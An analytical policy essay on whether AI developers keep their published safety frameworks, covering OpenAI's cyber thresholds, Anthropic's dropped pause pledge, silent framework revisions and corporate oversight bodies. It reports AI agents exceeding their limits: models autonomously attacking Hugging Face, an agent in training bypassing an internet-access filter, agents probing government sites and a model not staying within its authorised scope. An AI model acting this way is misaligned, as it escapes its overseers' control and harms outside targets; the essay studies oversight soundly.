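In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which raised the question of whether its models had reached Critical, the highest threshold in its framework. Two models took part, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. A model is Critical for cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

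Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the wording, because the model had worked alone over a weekend, tried different routes and combined several unknown flaws. He conceded that the wording left room for dispute, since the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating, but it called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

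On 7 August, OpenAI gave a partial answer in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), stating that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It didn't name the unreleased model from the attack or explain why the attack didn't meet the definition.

OpenAI probably had a good defence under the first definition, since one attack on one company doesn't show that a model can break into many critical systems. The second definition is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require many targets or flaws of every severity. Whether it applies depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether this was a new kind of attack. Experts could reasonably disagree about both, so the public evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI broke its limits. But OpenAI announced its rating without the reasoning outsiders would need to check it.

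Johnston had a stronger complaint about the safeguards at issue in February. Even on OpenAI's reading, a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy needs protection against misalignment, and models that pursue an attack for days seem to have both. OpenAI might answer that the framework requires those safeguards for a "large-scale internal deployment", and that a test isn't one. But it could no longer answer, as it did in February, that the model lacked autonomy.

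### Why OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work in 2026

OpenAI's handling of its next model, Astra, is the best evidence that a published threshold can change what a company does. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The next day it announced stricter security for the model and paused internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also extended automatic monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack and that it had based its decision on the framework's definition of Critical. The attack may still have made the company more careful, because critics had spent two weeks asking about that definition.

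The framework arguably required OpenAI to stop developing Astra entirely, but the company kept working on it wherever the new controls were in place. OpenAI could defend this by citing another passage of the framework, which requires extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach Critical. But in February it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it couldn't rule High out. If it had applied the same rule in August, it would have treated Astra as Critical at once and stopped development until it had specified a Critical standard.

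A broader pause followed. According to Axios's article on the framework's rewriting, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. By then it was dealing with both the attack and the doubts about Astra, so the pause can't be credited to the published threshold alone.

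On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to give the full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These restrictions were roughly what OpenAI's framework had promised. OpenAI's sacrifice was limited, because paying ChatGPT users were due to get the rest of the model within days. OpenAI also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough.

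A wider stop followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), connected the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI acted because its agents had done things online that they shouldn't have, not because a model had crossed a capability threshold.

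OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The framework may have played some part, since reliable obedience to instructions is one of the claims a misalignment safeguards report can rest on. But the reported reason was the test result itself, and no published number or rating required OpenAI to shelve the model.

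Anthropic also stopped work after incidents. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its policy no longer contained the original pledge to pause, so it appears to have held back more than it had promised to.

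These decisions are evidence that developers don't always put the next release first, but weaker evidence that they will keep a limit when nothing has visibly gone wrong. After a public break-in, a company that carries on risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so stopping may be in its own interest even without a published limit. Larch faces none of that pressure in May, when only its own staff know that the monitor doesn't work. The 2026 cases closest to Larch's are OpenAI's response to the tests of Astra and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI openly based only the first of these on a published threshold.

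### Scoring many companies at once

A handful of disputes can't show how often developers keep their word. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' written frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

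Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. xAI scored 16%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared a young industry with much older ones. The ranking also depends on giving the four parts of risk management equal weight and on using Anthropic's policy from before its 2026 revision. SaferAI, the group behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

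The study measured what companies promised rather than what they did, so a company's score doesn't show whether it kept its promises or how careful it was in private. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. The scores help explain why so many of the disputes stay unresolved. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate, and many reserved discretion over important steps such as a pause. It is hard to prove that a company has broken such vague promises. xAI's overall score was less than half of OpenAI's, but its breach was easier to establish because on that one point it had committed to a number.

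The closest thing to a systematic test of developers' conduct covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. These included testing their systems before release and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed about their behaviour. The original seven companies averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

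The gap may exist because the leading developers took their promises more seriously, had more staff to write reports, or were better suited to the commitments than companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which joined in the second group. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Some may have had poor security, while others may have had good security but kept the details private to avoid helping thieves. Wang, Huang and colleagues could not tell which was true from public documents, so their percentages are closer to a measure of how much compliance the companies demonstrated than of how often they complied.

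The individual cases also depend on what developers disclose. Outsiders could accuse xAI because it published its MASK score, and OpenAI because it described the limits of its internal monitoring. A developer that released a model in breach of its framework and disclosed neither the test results nor the state of its safeguards might never appear in the record.

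## Can a developer simply rewrite the limit?

A developer that doesn't want to break a limit can change it first. xAI's honesty threshold, which the company exceeded within a week of publishing it, lasted ten months. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers amend their frameworks, found that xAI replaced the number on 30 June 2026 with a general promise to apply "risk acceptance criteria" and published no notice of the change. If xAI now released another model with a dishonesty rate of 72%, it would break no numerical promise.

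Auditors and regulators who hold a company to its own framework have to use the current text, so whoever controls the text controls what they can enforce. Amendments can also remove the enforcers' powers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that rival models already pose. But the board only has to consult the trust before amending the policy, so it could remove the trust's veto. The trust's say over board seats does give the directors a reason to listen to it.

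### Anthropic's pause pledge

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for their level of capability. It weakened this promise in two steps. In October 2024 it wrote that if it couldn't immediately put the required safeguards in place, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and that the chief executive and another officer could approve stopgaps. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog, where the company said it was maintaining its commitment. Anthropic could reply that the stopgaps had to give the same level of assurance as the required safeguards. It also retained a promise to pause training in some cases, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy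 dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reports that Amodei and the board approved it unanimously. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

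Two promises to delay "highly capable" models remain, and both depend on rivals. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic would release it from both promises. Such a competitor is quite likely, since Amodei says the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

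### Why Anthropic dropped it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it wouldn't "actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". Larch has the same reason for releasing early when it expects Alder to. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*, which quotes Kaplan, reports that the Pentagon had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its models. The deadline probably didn't cause the change to the pledge, because it concerned limits on customers and Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had been pushing for the change for about a year.

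Anthropic gave further reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the safeguards planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining those safeguards leniently, but it said this would defeat the purpose.

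Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued mainly that without an automatic pause, Anthropic can describe its risks more candidly. Gallagher quotes him as saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. A finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years. Karnofsky didn't think the people rating the models had made unreasonable calls, but he expected the pressure to grow.

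This is a good argument against letting a company measure its own models when the result may ruin it, but a weaker one against the pause, because Anthropic could have relieved the pressure by having outsiders do the measuring. Karnofsky had a different objection to the pause itself. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone, before it could convince others of the danger, it would look alarmist and its rivals would take its place.

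He also argued that staff work harder towards goals they can reach. Anthropic's record since February gives this some support. One of its goals was to develop, by January 2027, an internal method for bypassing its chemical and biological weapons filters that worked as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and it wouldn't have had to hold back any model if it had failed.

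### Was it better to be honest?

Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. Karnofsky had pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy, though he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, responded that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was. Gallagher recalls that the writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She thinks Anthropic's requirements failed because they applied only to Anthropic, not because they were wrong.

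GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, makes the best case for the revision, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. If Anthropic would never have paused for years while its rivals went ahead, the pledge would have failed in the one situation it was for, and until then legislators would have wrongly believed that the danger was covered. Anthropic gave them some warning by withdrawing the pledge before reaching the higher thresholds. Larch would give them no warning if it rewrote its rule in the last week of May.

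That case is weaker if a pledge has value before the company breaks it, and the history of Anthropic's own policy suggests that it does. Anthropic says the old version pushed it to develop better filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons, which it needed to meet its own standard. Engineers trying to avoid a pause may build safeguards they would otherwise postpone, even if the managers would never have paused for long. Anthropic hopes public goals will have the same effect. They may, but the embarrassment of missing a goal is a smaller threat than a halt to training. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their promises without adopting the new reports.

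Anthropic has since shown that it can pause without a pledge. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). This supports Karnofsky's view that a company with committed staff doesn't need a rigid rule. But outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a pause that its policy doesn't require, and the company can resume releases whenever its management thinks it wise.

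### A detailed promise and a binding one

On 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Anthropic says it separated the two because it wants the voluntary policy to stay focused on the worst risks and the law defines catastrophic risk differently. According to Gallagher, the legal document is much less detailed and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them, so Anthropic's detailed commitments remain voluntary.

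Anthropic's commitment on security audits became much less specific, but possibly enforceable, when it moved from the voluntary policy to the legal framework. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic said it would develop plans for audits, which it expected to include sample-based checks of its controls and attacks by "industry-renowned" experts. Version 3.0 has no such passage. The nearest equivalent Zhu found is in the July 2026 compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that its controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". A company could satisfy this with a modest review. But if Anthropic stopped the reviews altogether, California might be able to act, which it could not have done over a purely voluntary promise.

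Suppose Larch also keeps two documents. In the detailed, voluntary one it promises a working exploit monitor, and in the one the law requires it promises "appropriate safeguards". If it releases the model on 1 June with only identity checks, it breaks the first promise but arguably keeps the second. An auditor hired to check legal compliance might well approve. Larch could also delete the monitor from the voluntary document without giving California a reason, because the state's rules on amendments cover only the framework the law requires. For the same reason, Anthropic probably had no legal duty to justify dropping its pause pledge.

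Anthropic's changelog suggests that the company also changes its voluntary policy first and then updates its legally binding compliance framework to match. In July 2026 it revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research "to align with" the latest version of the voluntary policy. One defence of keeping two documents is that if every sentence in the detailed policy carried a legal penalty, Anthropic's lawyers would probably cut it down, and the public would learn less about what the company plans to do. Legislators can avoid this choice between enforceability and detail only by deciding themselves what the binding document must contain.

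### How much do developers disclose when they amend a framework?

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many changes to a safety framework a reader could discover from the developer's own account of the revision. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files), nine related documents, and any changelogs, announcements or marked-up texts the developers had published, but could not find three known versions. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

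A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however firmly, from "must" down to "may". A change is material if it alters who must act, when, how firmly, how widely, what they must disclose or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn of each material change. Suppose Larch replaces "a working exploit monitor" with "appropriate safeguards". If it writes that it has relaxed its cyber safeguards, the change is announced. If it writes that it has revised them, the change is partially announced, because readers know which rule changed but not whether it became stricter or looser. If it mentions only "refined processes", the change is silent.

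Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number that the developer partially announced and S the number that were silent. The silent revision rate has two forms:

strict rate = (S + P)/M

lenient rate = S/M

When OpenAI replaced the trial version of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it made 42 material changes. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The unannounced changes were 24% of the total, or 57% if the partially announced ones are included.

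xAI made four of the twelve revisions and explained none of them. The other eight came with an account of the changes. Zhu counted 392 material changes in those eight, of which 64% were unannounced if partially announced changes are included and 30% if they are not. In a partially announced change, the developer named the type of commitment that had changed but didn't say how. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". It replaced this with "historical rates" and no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

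Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, and Zhu counts the end of the pause pledge as announced. But of the 86 material changes, 58 were unannounced on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. For instance, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of these edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta deleted the words "match or" from its scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones.

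Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not simply shrink. With those included, slightly under half of all material changes were weakenings. The study counts every change equally, though a new commitment to publish a report may be worth much less than an old one to stop training.

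Developers were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, but on the lenient reading the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely. The comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, two of them in OpenAI's revision and four in Anthropic's version 3.0.

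The exact percentages should be treated with caution. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. Language models did the first round of coding and the repeat rounds that tested its reliability. All were versions of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, and Anthropic's own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Two models that coded a sample separately agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material. They agreed much less on how fully the developer had announced it, and this agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate hardly changed. The strict rate does fall to 49% if changes are counted by framework section and a whole section counts as announced whenever the developer announced any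 change in it.

Zhu's study shows that a reader who relies on the changelog will miss a good deal of what changed. This matters for an auditor or regulator who sees only the latest text and treats the already weakened limits as the starting point. The study doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they have added. With only eight revisions, Zhu also couldn't establish that one kind of written account works better than another.

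### Rules for amending a framework

The law already regulates revisions, though lightly. According to Zhu, SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material modification to publish the new framework and a justification. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification. Signatories of the EU Code must assess their framework at least every twelve months and send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. Neither set of rules requires a developer to identify every commitment it has changed.

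If Larch had only the framework required by SB 53, it could reword its rule on 30 May, release the model on 1 June and wait until 29 June to explain the change. The table compares five stricter or looser rules for the same change.

| Rule | What Larch would have to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish the new framework and say why it changed | Larch could cite "experience with safeguards" and never mention the monitor |
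| Itemised list | State that it no longer requires a working monitor, and that the new rule is weaker | Larch could leave the item out, or publish the list after the release |
| Marked-up text | Show the old words crossed out beside the new ones | Readers might miss the change among hundreds of small edits |
| Notice period | Publish the change, say, 60 days before it takes effect | Larch could still weaken the rule for its next model |
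| Outside consent | Get approval from a body that its management doesn't control | The body might approve too easily, or block a sensible correction |

Zhu favours requiring developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the policy, in a form that readers can check against the text. Anthropic's minor revision of April 2026 shows why a list and a marked-up text work better together. In its public summary, Anthropic described two clarifications and some "smaller edits for style and clarity". Zhu found five material changes, four of which weakened the policy. All five were visible in the marked-up text, but the changelog and summary left two unclear or unmentioned, including a change to which internal models a risk report must cover. Even with the marked-up text, readers had to work out for themselves whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the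 policy.

A list of changes or a marked-up text makes weakening a limit more embarrassing but doesn't delay it. Anthropic's rule is to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so employees, customers and officials may have no time to object. A notice period would give them time and keep the old limit in force for the model that prompted the change. Larch would have to finish its monitor or openly break its promise.

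Notice periods should apply only to changes that weaken a limit, because delaying improvements would do harm. Someone would then have to decide which changes are weakenings, which is difficult when a change is mixed. Zhu judged that 54 changes both weakened and strengthened limits. A developer could also avoid the wait by calling a change a clarification, which is how OpenAI described a change to its misalignment safeguards in February. The rule would therefore have to cover reinterpretations of existing text as well as changes to the text.

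Of the five rules, only requiring outside consent could block a weakening altogether. Anthropic could give its trust this power by changing "in consultation with" to "with the consent of", provided the board couldn't later reverse the change on its own. But a developer that can't easily withdraw a promise has more reason to promise little. Anthropic's compliance framework illustrates this risk, since the company kept its detailed commitments out of the document that the law could enforce. A consent rule would therefore protect the public only if someone other than the developer also set a minimum for what the developer must promise in its framework.

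## Who inside the company can stop a release?

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can stop him. At Anthropic, management decides, with less direct interference. A trust elects some of the directors who oversee management but can seldom block a release itself. At both companies, the people who can block a release get most of their information from management.

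### A release decision at OpenAI

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company that builds and sells the models. The Foundation owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and also lets it remove them.

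OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees the evidence first, but the chief executive can ignore its recommendation. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, he or someone he designates also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who objects too often may not get a second term. The group does make the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

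OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, says only that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas under the framework the group reviews every release within scope. The post's wording may be weaker because it also covers many smaller decisions during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company was still working in late September on a framework to codify its new practices, so its written rules may lag behind what it does.

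The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is above the chief executive. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within the framework's thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Its chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, isn't a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. The Foundation's full board can dismiss the company's directors, who employ the chief executive.

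The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and counts it in OpenAI's favour. The testimony also weakens a criticism reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), in which Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so it can't rule out that the committee objected only when management was willing to wait.

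The committee also can't stop what it doesn't hear about. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cyber evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. The committee's remit includes development, but it is used to reviewing launches and might never see decisions like these about running tests.

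The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". If he meant that the nonprofit leaves safety to the company, that is hard to reconcile with the committee's powers.

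The two boards also have mostly the same members. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the new structure's first year, counts him and Kolter as the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who don't also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation's board dismissed the company's whole board, the other nine would be removing themselves from it. Two of the nine, appointed in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

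Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His advice also makes sense for judging his own committee, because it publishes almost nothing.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

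OpenAI accepted many of these arrangements to get its restructuring past the attorneys general of California, where it was based, and Delaware, where it was incorporated. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* reported that these officials could have complicated or even halted its plans. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

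The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the more detailed agreement, requires the company's directors to consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A contract between the company and the nonprofit must give the safety committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to give up its right to appoint the company's directors, and some notice before any material change to the committee's authority.

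California can enforce the agreement. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt releases, the attorney general would have a strong case, because OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" it. OpenAI might reply that the notice clause implies that it can change the committee's authority, but it would then have to explain what purpose the promise served.

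California would have a much weaker case if the committee kept its power and didn't use it. Suppose Larch had signed the same agreement, and its committee read the report on the broken monitor and approved the release anyway. The agreement lets the committee halt a release but sets no conditions under which it must. The attorney general would have to show either that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their duty to the mission or that the company's directors had considered profit, which they would be unlikely to record in the minutes.

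The agreement sets no fines, and its parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit. A suit would therefore most likely ask the court to make the nonprofit use its control over the company. The agreement gives members of the public no right to sue. They also can't tell how far the approval right extends, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates it or a definition of "safety and security". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company's lawyers oversee changes to that document and present material ones to the committee "for oversight", which may or may not mean that the committee can reject them.

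Delaware's commitments are similar. According to the forum post *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, both attorneys general decided not to object on the condition that OpenAI keep its word, and both reserved the right to go to court. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the Not For Private Gain report, describes the agreements as "additional hooks" for the two officials. The agreements are useful, but the officials had more leverage in 2025 before they signed, when they could still object to a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted. Now they would have to sue the restructured company and persuade a judge.

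### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Shareholders therefore can't easily sue directors for delaying a profitable model for safety reasons, but the law does little to make directors delay one. California's agreement with OpenAI is stricter than the statute because it requires directors to leave profit out of safety decisions.

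Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. When OpenAI restructured, it was worth about $500 billion, so a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. If the company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million will be enough. If criminals used an OpenAI model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have no claim under this law, because the company's public benefit purpose doesn't create a duty from directors to outsiders.

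Shareholders are also entitled to a statement at least every two years on how the company has pursued its public benefit. Delaware doesn't require the company to publish it. OpenAI has promised California a public report every year, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to disclose when the safety committee has delayed or halted a model.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the company follows its policy. Under version 2.2 of that policy, from 2025, the officer and the chief executive judged whether a model's safeguards were adequate, then shared their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic gave the job in 2024 to Kaplan, its chief science officer. He is well placed to understand the evidence, but he is part of the management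 he is supposed to check.

The trust's main power is over the board. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They would elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years. A board with that majority could replace the chief executive, so he has reason to listen to the trustees. But working through the board is a slow way to stop a launch. If Larch's trustees learned about the monitor in mid-May, they would have two weeks to persuade the directors, or replace some of them, before 1 June.

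The trust can also veto a risk report that relies heavily on the dangers of rival models, but the board could remove that power by amending the policy. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental arrangement and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. The 2023 description didn't give the percentages, so readers couldn't tell how hard such a change would be. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can a group of shareholders that has held a large enough stake for long enough. Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so the attorneys general had no conversion to bargain over.

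Google DeepMind's reviewers all work inside Google. Under its February 2025 framework, three bodies might approve DeepMind's response when a model nears a dangerous threshold: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (led by co-founder Shane Legg), DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. They can hold a model back as long as Google's management supports them. DeepMind sought a more independent legal structure for years, but Google ended the talks, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021.

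| Body | Does it see the evidence? | Can it block a release? | Who can remove its members? | Does the public see its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Yes, in full | No | The chief executive or his designee | No, but staff can request a summary |
| OpenAI's safety committee | What management sends and what it asks for | Yes | The Foundation's board | No; two delays came out in court |
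| OpenAI Foundation's board | Mostly through the committee | Yes, and it can dismiss the company's directors | Its own members | Appointments only, as a rule |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, in full | Jointly with the chief executive | The company's leadership | Partly, through risk reports |
| Anthropic's board | Through management's reports | Yes | The trust or other shareholders, depending on the seat | Rarely |
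| Anthropic's trust | Through risk reports, and outside reviews it can request | Only in one type of case | The trustees, when terms end | Appointments only, as a rule |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Yes | Yes, if management supports them | Google | No |

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest formal power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week, and three of the four directors soon left the board.

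The employees were loyal to Altman, and many also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors had given the staff almost no explanation and had no successor the staff would accept, so a better-prepared board might have won.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dispute for OpenAI and concluded that the board had acted within its authority, and had done so because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The dispute wasn't about a release, and employees who wouldn't accept the loss of their chief executive might well accept a month's delay to one model. Kolter's testimony suggests that they have. But if the chief executive refused to delay a release, the directors would have to dismiss him to get their way, and nothing in the 2025 agreements prevents the staff and Microsoft from responding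 as they did in 2023.

The dismissed board had complained, among other things, that it lacked information. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Kolter's right to attend the company's board meetings should help him learn about launches beforehand. It helps less with inaccurate information, because he would hear the same account as the directors and would need someone lower in the company to correct it.

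### Employees as a check

At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework through the company's Raising Concerns Policy and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. These channels are useful when management doesn't know about a problem. At Larch, the chief executive already knows about the monitor, so reporting it to him achieves nothing.

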